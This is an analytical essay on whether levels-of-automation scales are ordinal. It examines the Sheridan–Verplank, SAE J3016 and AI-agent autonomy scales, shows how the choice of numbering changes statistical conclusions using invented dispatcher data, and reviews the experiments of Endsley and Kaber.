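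The bluntest report from users comes from oil drilling. In 2014 Jamieson attended a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop on drilling automation, where Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oil services company Schlumberger, presented the Sheridan–Verplank and Endsley–Kaber lists. Chapman said that a technical group had been reviewing the approach over its previous five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone present found it useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson asked whether he had understood correctly, Chapman replied that the group considered levels an abstraction not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

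The audience's silence is weak evidence, since people stay quiet at workshops for many reasons, but Chapman's answer was clear and his group had spent time on the question. The group rejected the levels as a design tool, though, and nothing in the story suggests that the drillers had found two levels in the wrong order, or had even looked.

Jamieson and Skraaning met the same limitation when they helped develop plans for operating highly automated nuclear plants. They had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with one agent that represented them all, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. They found no useful guidance on either question in research on levels. Two plants could be at level 5 on every function and still differ in both respects.

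They also object that levels predict people's performance poorly in complex work, a claim based partly on their reanalysis of earlier data. They suspect the concept itself is at fault, and doubt that a more detailed list would predict any better. Poor prediction would be a serious failing in a design tool, but like the times in the nuclear plant simulation, it can't show by itself that the levels are out of order.

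A list that is only partly in order may still be useful. An engineer can use Endsley and Kaber's levels to think of arrangements they might otherwise overlook. The order of the levels doesn't matter for that purpose, so the rigid system could come before or after blended decision-making.

Kaber's 2019 recommendations give levels a role of this kind. He suggests using the original approach early in a project to identify feasible ways of dividing the functions and to project how the system might perform. For later stages, he recommends several other methods, including coactive design, and more detailed descriptions of the levels. Designers need only a list to identify the possible divisions, but they need evidence about each division to project performance. They need a ranking only if they want to predict the effect of one division from results for those above and below it.

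Jamieson and Skraaning report that Kaber also gives practical reasons for keeping the levels, including that they are handy and that researchers have nothing better to offer designers. They reply that a handy tool is of little help if its predictions are unreliable, and that critics can reject a theory without having a replacement. Their reply is fair as far as prediction goes, but a designer who only wants a checklist of possibilities can accept it and still use the levels.

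Other contributors take positions between these. Kaber reports that Mary Cummings thinks levels are useful in design only for classifying systems, which leaves open whether the classes are in order. Endsley finds levels useful but treats them as one factor among several, alongside interface design and the way people and automation interact. EE World Online quotes John Lee as saying that looking at a system from several perspectives may work better than refining the single question of "who does what". All three could accept that the ten descriptions are in order without changing their advice.

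Regulators also have practical reasons for not relying on levels of automation. Kaliardos explains that when the FAA approves an aircraft design, specialists may examine hundreds of functions and subfunctions, including how each is implemented and what it assumes about the pilots. They don't use categories of automation because these hide details that the approval depends on. A follow-up to the flight-deck report, the FAA's *ACT ARC Recommendation 16-10*, similarly says that airline policies had concentrated on automated systems or specified levels, when the pilots' real task was to manage the aircraft's path, with automation as a tool. For example, a pilot can be using the prescribed level while the aircraft descends too early.

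EE World Online quotes Sheridan's view in the exchange that a science of dividing functions between people and automation may be out of reach. He expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art, and trial and error.

Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, also quote his statement that the levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". The 1978 report likewise presented them as options. Neither of these remarks withdraws the idea that the options run from less automation to more, because options can be ordered without the order telling designers which one to choose.

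Sheridan gave the driving levels as an example of levels that don't suit their context. Canellas and Haga agree, and they object mainly to the job that level 2 leaves to the driver. The car steers and controls its speed, while the driver has to watch the road and the automation and be ready to take over immediately. They argue that decades of research have shown that people are bad at monitoring for long periods. This objection would hold even if level 2 were exactly one step above level 1.

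## Scales rebuilt on one dimension or on several

One way to repair the ten-level scale is to rank only one property. Another is to record several properties instead of assigning a single number. People who classify automated cars and AI agents have tried both.

### The driving levels

The engineering association SAE International first published its levels of driving automation in 2014, in the standard J3016. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Its six levels depend on whether a person or the system does each part of the driving while a feature is switched on. One part is fallback, which means dealing with a failure, or with conditions the feature can't handle, for example by stopping at the roadside.

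| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person, usually on request | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

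Each step up to level 4 gives the system one more part of the job, and the last step removes the limits on where and when it can drive. No step gives anything back to the driver, so each level dominates the one below on these columns, and all 15 pairs of levels are in order. As on the ten-level scale, though, different steps change different things.

Some steps between levels also change things that the table doesn't list. A level 3 system has to hand over control immediately when the person asks, but a level 4 system may delay, for example until it has steered the car out of a tightly spaced convoy. The step from 3 to 4 can therefore remove some of the person's power to intervene, as well as the duty to provide fallback. Both changes are towards more automation, so the levels stay in order.

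SAE's level numbers are ordinal for how much of the driving the system does, because a higher number means that the system does at least as many parts of the job. Swapping the numbers for partial and full automation would lose that information. SAE itself describes the levels as a "step-wise progression", though it calls the numbers "nominal, rather than ordinal" on the grounds that they imply no hierarchy of merit, technical sophistication or order of deployment. The numbers are nominal for those three properties, which are separate from how much of the driving the system does.

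The disclaimer about sophistication is justified. Driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at level 4 for decades, while a level 3 car that handles mixed traffic and bad weather needs much better technology. SAE explains that a system's role and its operating conditions are independent, and that the standard "collapses these two axes" for simplicity. The shuttle provides its own fallback and the car handles more conditions, so neither ranks above the other if both properties count. SAE therefore asks people to state a feature's operating conditions along with its level.

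Others infer more from the level numbers. *Data Agents* (2026) uses J3016 as the model for six levels of AI systems that manage and analyse data, and calls the levels a "hierarchy". Van Nes, Christoph and van Schagen (2025), in *How to navigate the intermediate levels of vehicle automation?*, write that each SAE level introduces more technology and reduces the driver's role. They are right about the driver's role, but the shuttle is a counterexample to the claim about technology.

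SAE also forbids fractional levels such as 2.5, although an ordinal scale can always take a new level between two others, as it did with Inagaki's level 6.5. SAE forbids them because it wants people to know from the number what their job is. If a car can provide its own fallback in most conditions but not all, somebody must still be ready to take over, so the car stays at level 3. The rule keeps that duty clear, but it gives the same level to a car that requests a takeover every day and one that does so once a year.

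### What the driving levels leave out

J3016 covers only features that do part of the driving continuously. It excludes automatic emergency braking, stability control and lane-keeping assistance, because they step in briefly and do not change the driver's role. It also excludes warnings.

A car with all of these features and no others is at level 0, like a car with none of them. Yet an emergency brake that acts without warning would be at level 7 of the ten-level scale. A car with only adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the traffic, is at level 1. It ranks above the first car, although each of the two automates something that the other leaves to its driver.

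Choosing the destination and the route doesn't affect the level either. A taxi can be level 5 whether its passenger or its fleet software decides where it goes.

The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do. SAE holds that no set of tests could conclusively determine the level. A level 4 prototype stays at level 4 while a test driver supervises it, and a person who falls asleep in a level 3 car is still supposed to provide the fallback. Assigning levels by design avoids the confusion in Inagaki's account of the combat aircraft, where the level changed with the pilot's response. But the level then describes how people and systems are supposed to behave. Canellas and Haga object that this adds to the driver's uncertainty about what needs monitoring.

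### Grading AI agents by the user's role

AI agents are programs that use an AI model to take actions, such as browsing the web or running code. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades them on one property, how far designers intend an agent to operate without its user's involvement.

| Level | User's role | Who plans | What the user does or can do |
|---|---|---|---|
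| 1 | Operator | User | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edits the agent's work and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Agent, with the user's advice | Gives feedback, pauses the agent and asks for changes |
| 4 | Approver | Agent | Approves important actions and helps when the agent is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Agent | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

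Every step reduces the user's involvement, so the five roles are ordered. But Feng and colleagues call involvement "multifaceted", and some steps change several facets at once. From level 2 to level 3, the agent takes the lead in planning, and the user may also lose the power to edit its work or take over. A designer could easily make one of these changes without the other.

Real products can separate approving an agent's actions beforehand from intervening while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, users have to approve each action. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.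 Anthropic attributes this to experienced users stepping in when something went wrong instead of checking each action beforehand.

An automatically approved session has no clear place among the five roles. The user approves nothing, as at level 5, but can interrupt and redirect the agent, which level 5 rules out. Compared with a level 4 user who only approves actions and removes obstacles, this user has less say before an action and more say during the work. The two arrangements therefore cannot be ranked by user involvement, even though it was meant to be a single dimension.

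Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before stopping. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Time is measured on a ratio scale, but that doesn't mean turn length measures autonomy on one. Anthropic points out that a more capable model may finish the same work sooner, which would shorten its turns even though the user was no more involved.

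Feng and colleagues propose a different measurement, in which an agent's level depends on the least help it needs to succeed at a task. A tester first gives the agent the task without help, then adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until the agent succeeds. To save money, the tester may start with a middle level of help, reducing it after a success and increasing it after a failure.

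That shortcut assumes that more help never makes the result worse, yet Feng and colleagues say elsewhere that it can. Suppose an agent passes alone at level 5, fails at levels 4 and 3 because the user misleads it, and passes at level 2 because the user takes over the hard parts. A tester who starts at level 5 records level 5, but one who starts at level 3 sees a failure, adds help and records level 2. The procedure also measures how much help an agent needs, whereas the definition concerns how much user involvement the agent's designers built in.

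Feng and colleagues deliberately leave agency, which depends on the tools an agent can use, out of their autonomy scale. In their example, one agent can only use a calculator but runs continuously without supervision, while another has many tools but often asks for feedback. The calculator agent is more autonomous, though it can do far less. Leaving out agency keeps the scale to one property, but anyone comparing how much damage the two agents could do needs to consider agency too.

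Role names can also mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to classify agents, includes a scale on which the AI is a consultant at level 2, meaning that the person asks it for advice. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant at level 3 and gives the AI advice.

### Agents on a grid

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, put the missing property back. They combine five levels of autonomy, adapted from Feng and colleagues, with five levels of agency:

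1. The agent works only with the material it receives.
2. It can also use safe internal tools.
3. It can read outside sources.
4. It can make changes that are easy to undo.
5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments.

The last two levels address a gap in the ten-level scale, which does not distinguish an ambulance that someone can recall from a missile that nobody can recall.

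Safin and Balta describe four designs that differ in agency and autonomy. The "baseline" is low on both, and the "transformative agent" is high on both. The "supertool" can update official records but acts only on command, while the "autonomous monitor" scans new legislation by itself but can't change any records. Five of the six pairs can be ranked. The exception is the supertool and the monitor, because the supertool has more agency and the monitor has more autonomy.

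Safin and Balta also draw curves through designs that would be equally acceptable in a given setting. The curves produce a ranking, but a hospital and a tax office could draw them differently. Safin and Balta present the curves as a sketch and give no formula for them.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses two five-level lists, one for what an agent can do and another for what its organisation allows it to do. Capability informs permission but doesn't determine it. The separate lists avoid mixing the two properties, which Naikar warned against.

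*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) scores each system from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including memory, use of its surroundings and goal formation. Each dimension gets one score for when a person is using the system and another for when the system is idle. Presgraves averages the seven scores for each condition but refuses to combine the two averages.

| System | Average in use | Average when idle |
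|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | 1.57 | 0.86 |

Siri and ChatGPT are incomparable here because Siri makes more use of its surroundings when someone is using it, while ChatGPT can do scheduled research when nobody is. Of the ten pairs in the table, seven are comparable on the two averages, but only five on all fourteen scores. The averages put Manus and Claude Code above Siri, even though Siri scores higher than either on memory when idle. Accepting those two rankings requires treating the steps from 0 to 5 as equally large and the seven dimensions as equally important.

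The scores are provisional because Presgraves was the only rater and worked mainly from public documents. A sixth system, Airi, came first on both averages, but Presgraves developed it.

### Human control and computer automation

Shneiderman's proposal in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* concerns products of every kind. It draws computer automation along one axis and human control along the other, which gives four regions:

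| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | Shneiderman's usual goal for complex tasks |
| Low human control | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers |

A surgical robot illustrates Shneiderman's goal of combining high automation with high human control, because it can help a surgeon make more precise cuts in organs that are hard to reach. He doesn't want every product to combine the two, because an airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, and people ride bicycles partly for the pleasure of mastering a skill.

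Shneiderman's objection to the ten-level scale also covers the SAE levels. Whether such lists force a choice between automation and human control depends on the size of the task. A camera can set the focus and exposure while the photographer chooses the subject and the moment, so automation and human control are both high for the photograph as a whole. But either the photographer or the camera sets the focus. Sheridan and Verplank wrote their levels for a single step, where an action can't both wait for approval and go ahead without it. Shneiderman's criticism is therefore stronger against people who give a whole product one level.

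Even for a single step, a person's control over the result can differ from their control over the action. The busy dispatcher who could veto journeys got the desired outcome more often than the one who had to approve every journey.

These axes still allow some rankings. An airbag is more automated than a bicycle but gives a person less control. A surgical robot that improves on an older model in both respects ranks above it overall, with no need to weight the axes. The airbag and the bicycle have no overall ranking, and a designer has little use for one.

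### Four dimensions of vehicle control

The LINT model, which dates from 2018, describes how people and computers control vehicles. Its letters stand for four dimensions:

- **Location** runs from local to remote control.
- **Identity** runs from human to computer.
- **Number of agents** concerns how far control is centralised.
- **Time** covers how the arrangement adapts as conditions change.

Only identity, meaning whether a person or a computer drives, corresponds directly to more or less automation. If a driver leaves the car and steers it from a control room, the location changes but a person is still driving. J3016 likewise allows for remote drivers without giving their cars a different level. If one central computer replaces a separate computer in every car, control becomes more centralised, but computers still do the driving.

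Looking for dominance across all four dimensions would therefore make little sense, because remote control isn't "more" than local control. Researchers can still use the model to compare cases that differ on only one dimension. For example, they could compare a human and a computer that each control one car from the same place, and attribute any difference in performance to identity. If a remote computer did better than a driver in the car, however, they couldn't tell whether identity or location was responsible.

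A scheme with several dimensions can also guide a decision without ranking designs. Van Nes and colleagues plot the driver's fitness to drive against the automation's, both of which can change during a trip. If heavy rain disables the sensors, the driver should drive. If the driver is distracted and the automation is working well, the automation should take over or offer to. If both are fit, the driver can choose, and if neither is, the car should stop safely. The plot compares the driver with the automation in one car at one moment, so using it doesn't require ranking cars by how automated they are.

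### When a simple list is enough

A list has the advantage of being easy to remember. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public handout, divides the SAE levels into those at which "you are driving" and those at which "you are not driving". Few people would learn as much from a four-dimensional model. But the handout's division groups level 3 with level 5, although a person may have to take over at level 3.

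A list also gives specialists a common language. In an interview with the magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), one of the people behind J3016 called it a convention that "could be other than it is", and added that without it people couldn't even have their arguments about it. That is a good defence of agreed definitions, but it would apply equally to six categories with names instead of numbers.

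Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Levels of Automation*, find that levels are very valuable to engineers but not clear enough on their own for users. Users experience a car switching between modes, and they can tell only a limited number of them apart. A car with features at levels 1 to 4, plus manual driving, has five modes and up to 5 × 4 = 20 switches between them.

A rough order may also be enough for choosing between very different designs. Safin and Balta's grid has 25 combinations of autonomy and agency levels. Adding a design's two levels gives a single total, and the table shows how often the design with the higher total dominates the other.

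| Difference between totals | Pairs of designs | Share in which one dominates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0% |
| 1 | 80 | 50% |
| 2 | 68 | 68% |
| 3 | 52 | 85% |
| 4 or more | 70 | 100% |

A design that is at least one level behind on one dimension can be at most four levels ahead on the other, so its total can be at most three points higher. A lead of four points or more therefore guarantees dominance. Someone choosing between designs that far apart can rely on the total, however they weight the two dimensions.

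The guarantee holds only if the total includes every dimension that matters. A calculator agent at Feng and colleagues' level 5 is four levels above a level 1 agent that can make payments, but neither ranks above the other once agency is also counted. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts those five levels and calls for more rigorous governance at higher ones. If autonomy alone decided the rules, the calculator agent would face stricter rules than the agent that can make payments.

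Some uses of a list of levels need only a cut-off. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) included only agents that reached at least level 2 on the scale of user roles and met other criteria. Any order-preserving renumbering of the levels would have admitted the same agents, as long as the cut-off was renumbered too. For each of the 30 agents included, the index recorded the level and, in separate fields, approval requirements, monitoring and emergency stops.

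## Level as the independent variable in an experiment

An experimenter can study how automation affects people by giving participants the same task at several levels of automation and comparing how they do. Level is then the independent variable, the one the experimenter sets. A common outcome measure is return-to-manual performance, which is how well people do the task themselves after the automation has failed.

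The experimenter also has to choose a statistical analysis, which may treat the levels as names, use their order, or use the distances between their numbers. An analysis that assumes more about the levels can detect an effect with fewer participants if its assumptions are right, but may miss or misdescribe the effect if they're wrong.

### What each analysis assumes

Suppose four groups of dispatchers work with the ambulance computer at levels 2, 5, 6 and 10. The computer then fails, and they have to find and send crews themselves. These are their invented recovery scores, out of 100:

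| Level | What the computer did before it failed | Average recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Listed all the crews | 70 |
| 5 | Sent its chosen crew if the dispatcher approved | 66 |
| 6 | Sent its chosen crew unless the dispatcher vetoed it | 50 |
| 10 | Sent its chosen crew and ignored the dispatcher | 48 |

Analysis of variance tests whether the group averages differ by more than we would expect from the spread of scores within each group. It does not use the order of the conditions, so the result would be the same if the experimenter had called them red, blue, green and yellow. The test therefore works equally well for systems that nobody can rank.

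A trend test needs the order of the levels but not the distances between them. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test is for experiments with different people in each condition. With ten dispatchers in each of the four groups, it compares every pair of dispatchers from different groups and counts how often the one at the lower level did better. That makes 600 comparisons, and the dispatcher at the lower level should do better in about 300 of them if level makes no difference.

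Page's test is for experiments in which the same people work in every condition. It ranks each person's four scores from 1 to 4, multiplies each rank by the condition's place in the predicted order, and adds the products. Each person contributes between 20 and 30 points, and 25 on average if level makes no difference. Both tests give the same result whether the experimenter numbers the conditions 2, 5, 6 and 10 or 1, 2, 3 and 4.

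Linear regression fits a straight line to the scores, so it depends on the distances between levels. With the published level numbers, the line has to fall three times as far between levels 2 and 5 as between levels 5 and 6. Polynomial contrasts add curves to the line, and software usually calculates them as if the conditions were equally spaced. Bürkner and Charpentier (2020), in *Modelling monotonic effects of ordinal predictors in Bayesian regression models*, note that the statistical language R does this to ordinal variables by default. They object that equal spacing is an oversimplification and that the results are hard to interpret.

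The table shows results for the dispatchers' scores under two numberings. R² is the share of the variation in the four averages that the line accounts for. Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 to 1, is a correlation between two rankings that uses only order.

| Numbering | Slope | R² | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level number (2, 5, 6, 10) | −2.9 | 0.75 | −1 |
| Rank (1, 2, 3, 4) | −8.2 | 0.91 | −1 |

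The slopes are in different units, points per level and points per condition, but they imply similar falls over the whole range, about 23 and 25 points. The difference in fit is more serious. It arises because most of the fall in scores comes between levels 5 and 6, which are one level apart on the published scale but take up a third of the range when the experimenter uses ranks.

The choice between level numbers and ranks can change the conclusion. If we treat the four averages as the only data, the usual test shows that chance alone would produce a fit at least this good 13% of the time with level numbers and 4.8% of the time with ranks. Researchers conventionally call a result significant below 5%, so the same scores would be significant with ranks but not with level numbers. This happens even though the two numberings have a correlation of 0.98, which many people would take as proof that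 the choice doesn't matter.

Kendall's tau is −1 both times because the average score falls with each higher level. Four averages can come in 24 orders, two of them perfect trends (one rising, one falling), so chance would produce a perfect trend 8.3% of the time. A real analysis would also use the individual scores, which hold much more information.

Regression on level numbers isn't necessarily a mistake, even if the levels are only ordinal. The line describes these four conditions and predicts a score of about 52 at level 8, which an experimenter could check. Using only the ranks, level 8 falls between the third and fourth conditions, so the prediction could be anything from 46 to 54. A score of 52 would show only that the published numbers were convenient for predicting recovery scores, not that each level added an equal amount of automation.

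### What the assumptions save or cost

Abelson and Tukey (1963), in *Efficient Utilization of Non-Numerical Information in Quantitative Analysis*, worked out how much a wrong guess about spacing costs. They considered tests that give each condition a weight, with the weights adding up to zero, and then take the weighted sum of the averages. A regression on equally spaced conditions is a test of this kind, with weights of −3, −1, 1 and 3 for four conditions. The size of the signal compared with its random error is

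(*β*/*σ*) × *r*,

where *β* is the size of the true effect, *σ* is the standard deviation of the error in each average, and *r* is the correlation between the weights and the true pattern of effects. Quadrupling the number of participants halves *σ*, so the number needed is proportional to 1/*r*². If *r* is 0.9, the experimenter needs about 23% more people than with perfect weights.

If the dispatchers' four averages are the true ones, the *r*² for each numbering is the R² in the table above. The next table compares the number of participants needed for an 80% chance of a significant result, with the number for analysis of variance set at 100. The figures are approximations for large groups of equal size.

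| Analysis | What it uses | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of variance | Names | 100 |
| Regression on level number | Published distances | 96 |
| Jonckheere–Terpstra test | Order | 83 |
| Regression on rank | Equal distances | 79 |
| Regression on the true spacing | Correct distances | 72 |

Regression on level number assumes the most about the published scale but gains almost nothing from those assumptions here, while the trend test does better by assuming only the order. The possible reduction in sample size is larger with all ten levels in the experiment, because analysis of variance then has to cover many more patterns of difference. A regression on the true spacing would need only about half as many people as analysis of variance.

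If the order is right, *r*² can't fall below 0.6 with four conditions and equally spaced weights. It falls that low when the whole effect comes at the first or last step, and the experimenter then needs 120 participants on the scale of the table. If the effect goes down and then back up by the same amount, *r* is zero and these weights can't detect the pattern with any number of participants, but analysis of variance would still detect it.

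Toxicologists have the same difficulty with doses, since they don't know in advance whether harm depends on the dose, its logarithm or its rank. The Tukey–Ciminera–Heyse method tests for a trend using each of the three and corrects for multiple testing. An experimenter could do this with levels of automation, but the correction doesn't fix the problem if the levels are in the wrong order.

### Curves that depend on the numbering

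Researchers may also want to know whether the harm from automation speeds up or levels off as automation increases. An ordinal scale can't answer that. In this invented example, recovery scores fall from 70 to 50 across four levels:

| Level | Recovery score | New code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 1 |
| 4 | 68 | 2 |
| 6 | 62 | 8 |
| 8 | 50 | 32 |

When plotted against the level numbers, the score falls by 1 point per level at first, then by 3, then by 6. A researcher might conclude that a little automation is safe but that the danger then grows quickly. When plotted against the new codes, which keep the levels in the same order, the score falls by 2 points per unit, then by 1, then by half a point, and the same researcher would conclude that the first increase in automation does the most damage.

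A third set of codes, 0, 2, 8 and 20, would make the line perfectly straight, because each code is the number of points lost so far. This works for any set of scores that falls with each new level, so a good straight-line fit means little if the experimenter chose the codes after seeing the scores.

The same problem affects claims that automation harms one group more than another. Suppose novices and experienced dispatchers both score 70 in the first of three conditions and 58 in the last. The novices lose 10 points at the first step and 2 at the second, while the experienced dispatchers lose 2 and then 10.

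| Codes for the three conditions | Novices' slope | Experienced dispatchers' slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| 1, 2, 10 | −0.9 | −1.3 |
| 1, 9, 10 | −1.3 | −0.9 |

Which group seems more sensitive to automation depends on the number assigned to the middle condition. Comparing the groups within one condition avoids this problem, because in the middle condition the novices average 60 and the experienced dispatchers average 68, whatever that number is.

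### When an intermediate level comes out best

Many people hope to find an intermediate level that keeps the operator involved but still saves work. A finding that such a level does best, such as level 6 being the fastest in the simulated nuclear plant, still holds if the levels are renumbered in any way that preserves their order.

But it does need a settled order, and some pairs of levels don't have one. On Endsley and Kaber's list, for example, the rigid system can go below, between or above blended decision-making and automated decision-making. Suppose an experiment gave scores of 60 for blended decision-making, 75 for the rigid system and 65 for automated decision-making.

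| Place of the rigid system | Scores from lowest level to highest | Apparent finding |
|---|---|---|
| Between the others, as published | 60, 75, 65 | The middle level is best |
| Below both | 75, 60, 65 | The middle level is worst |
| Above both | 60, 65, 75 | More automation is better |

Experimenters can't use a trend test to choose between these findings, because they must specify the order of the levels first. They could leave the incomparable pairs out of the Jonckheere–Terpstra count and use only the comparison between blended and automated decision-making. To estimate the counts expected by chance, they could have a computer shuffle the participants among the conditions thousands of times and repeat the count each time. This test leaves out the data from the rigid system, but an analysis of variance can still include them.

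A broader version of the claim also holds in every permissible order, because decision support always ranks below the rigid system and supervisory control always ranks above it. If the rigid system did better than both, it would be right to say that something between them works best.

### Endsley and Kaber's experiment

Endsley and Kaber tested all ten of their levels with 30 students. Two papers, one from 1997 and a fuller one from 1999, appear to describe this experiment. Kaber and Endsley explain that boxes of different colours and sizes moved at different speeds towards the centre of a screen. The students were rewarded for eliminating boxes and penalised for letting them reach the centre. There were always too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students, the computer or both had to plan which ones to eliminate.

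The experiment had four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times, and the students had to work by hand for a minute each time. In the other two, the simulation froze at three random times, and the students answered questions about what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next. If each student did four trials in all and the experimenters spread them evenly across the levels, each level had 12 trials, only six of them with failures.

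The medical database PubMed indexes the 1999 paper under analysis of variance, which doesn't require the levels to be ordered. The comparisons in the 1997 paper are also between named levels or groups of levels. Twelve of the 45 pairs of levels differ in only one function, so the experimenters could make several comparisons as if they had varied each function separately. The table shows how the number of boxes students dealt with changed under normal conditions.

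| Function | Levels compared | Boxes dealt with |
|---|---|---|
| Generating options | Person alone (2, 3) and both together (4, 5, 6, 8) | Fewer when both generated |
| Selecting an option | Person (5), both (6) and computer (8) | No significant difference |
| Selecting an option | Person (7) and computer (9) | No significant difference |
| Implementing it | Person (1) and some help from the computer (2, 3) | Many more with help |

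The first row as a whole doesn't isolate the effect of generating options, because levels 6 and 8 also automate some of the selecting. But levels 2 and 4 differ only in who generates the options, and so do levels 3 and 5. In the last row, the computer also helps with monitoring at levels 2 and 3, so automating the implementing may not account for all of the gain.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports that joint generation was also worse than generation by the computer alone. The effect of "both" was therefore not between those of "person" and "computer", even though "both" is between them as a description of who does the work. Kaber and Endsley suggest that the students had too much to do when they shared the planning.

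An analysis that coded the three arrangements as 0, 1 and 2 could have missed this. If the average scores were 80, 60 and 80, the regression line would be flat. The researcher would report that it makes no difference who generates the options, although the middle arrangement scores 20 points lower than the other two. Treating the arrangements as unordered categories would have avoided the mistake.

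Other outcomes gave different results. The students let the most boxes reach the centre under manual control and the fewest at levels 7 (rigid system) and 8 (automated decision-making). The human and the computer both generate options at level 8, so sharing that task did no obvious harm on this measure. A student who eliminates many easy boxes may still let urgent ones through, so the number eliminated and the number that reach the centre measure different things.

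When the automation failed, students recovered better if they had taken part in implementing the choices. They did worse if they had worked at level 3 or 8, where they could queue up boxes in advance. Kaber and Endsley think these students were concentrating on future boxes and overlooked what was currently happening. Level 3, batch processing, was therefore one of the worst levels when the automation failed, although it was one of the best during normal operation.

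Situation awareness followed yet another pattern. It differed significantly only in how well students understood the state of the task. They understood it better at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the computer at least shared in the selecting, than at the other levels, including manual control. This goes against the common expectation that people understand less as the computer does more, though the task was fast and the students may have had more time to look at the screen. The 1999 paper also found a lower workload when the computer did the selecting.

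Kaber and Endsley conclude that intermediate levels improved performance. They call levels 2 and 3 low-intermediate and attribute the reduction in missed boxes to upper-intermediate levels, so "intermediate" covers most of the list. In this broad sense, the claim holds however the three uncertain comparisons are resolved, because manual control and full automation are at the two ends in every permissible order. But it gives a designer little guidance, because the best level was near the bottom of the list for one outcome and near the top for another.

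The differences between functions are better evidence than the differences between individual levels, because they combine more trials. But sorting coloured boxes is very different from running a refinery or a power station. Kaber himself has argued for moving research away from constrained, artificial tasks, and Jamieson and Skraaning agree.

### Comparing two conditions or a few

Some experiments avoid the problem by using few conditions or by reporting only the extremes. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) describes an experiment by Endsley and Kiris with five levels. At the first level, the person decided and acted without help. At the second, the computer suggested an action. At the third, it acted if the person agreed, at the fourth, it acted unless the person vetoed the action, and at the fifth, it did everything. These correspond roughly to levels 1, 4, 5, 6 and 10 of the Sheridan–Verplank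 scale.

Gawron reports that manual control gave the highest percentage of correct responses and full automation the lowest. This finding compares two conditions, so it does not depend on how the three levels between them are ordered. Claiming that performance fell as automation rose would require that order, and estimating how much it fell per level would also require the distances between levels.

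*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compares manual control with partial and full automation while pilots performed tracking, monitoring and targeting tasks. The computer helped only with targeting. With partial automation, it found and identified targets, and the pilot controlled the weapon's release. With full automation, it also released the weapon. Tracking errors were greater under manual control than in either automated condition, but pilots responded faster to the monitoring task with partial than with full automation.

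The paper concludes that pilots should keep final control over the weapon. Comparing the two automated conditions supports that conclusion more directly than a trend over all three would, because those two differ mainly in who releases the weapon. The comparison also shows an effect on work the computer had not taken over, since the pilots did the monitoring by hand throughout.

The assumed distance between levels can't distort the fit of a regression with only two conditions, because two points always lie on a straight line. Du, Niu and colleagues (2019) used such a regression in *Performance, workload, and situation awareness in manual and automation-aided rendezvous and docking* to predict how well operators docked a spacecraft. Automation predicted workload (coefficient −0.576) and situation awareness (0.503), which in turn predicted the docking result (−0.590 and 0.348, respectively).

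Multiplying the coefficients along each path gives an effect of about 0.34 through workload and 0.18 through awareness. If automation had two values in this analysis, manual and automation-aided, coding them with any other two numbers in the same order would give the same standardised results. Reversing the codes would reverse the signs, so a reader has to know which condition had the higher code. With a third condition, the sizes of the coefficients would also depend on where the experimenter placed it relative to the other two.

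### Varying the dimensions separately

The ten-level scale combines who chooses, when the computer acts and what it reports. An experimenter can vary these three factors separately and test every combination in a crossed, or factorial, design. The analysis then uses the factors instead of the levels, so it doesn't matter whether the levels are ordered.

This example has two execution rules (approval and automatic action) and two feedback rules (a message after every journey and no messages). The table gives invented scores for the dispatchers' situation awareness.

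| | Messages | No messages |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 80 | 70 |
| Automatic | 75 | 50 |

The full table shows that automatic action lowers awareness by only 5 points if the messages stay on. Turning the messages off lowers it by 10 points when the dispatcher approves each journey and by 25 points when the computer acts alone. If the experimenter had compared only level 5 with level 10, using the top left and bottom right cells, awareness would have fallen by 30 points, and a reader might have attributed the drop to automatic action.

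Both approval systems are at level 5 in the 2000 wording, so a researcher designing an experiment from the level numbers would have no reason to include the top right cell. Without that cell, nobody could tell that messages matter more when the dispatcher has no say in the decision.

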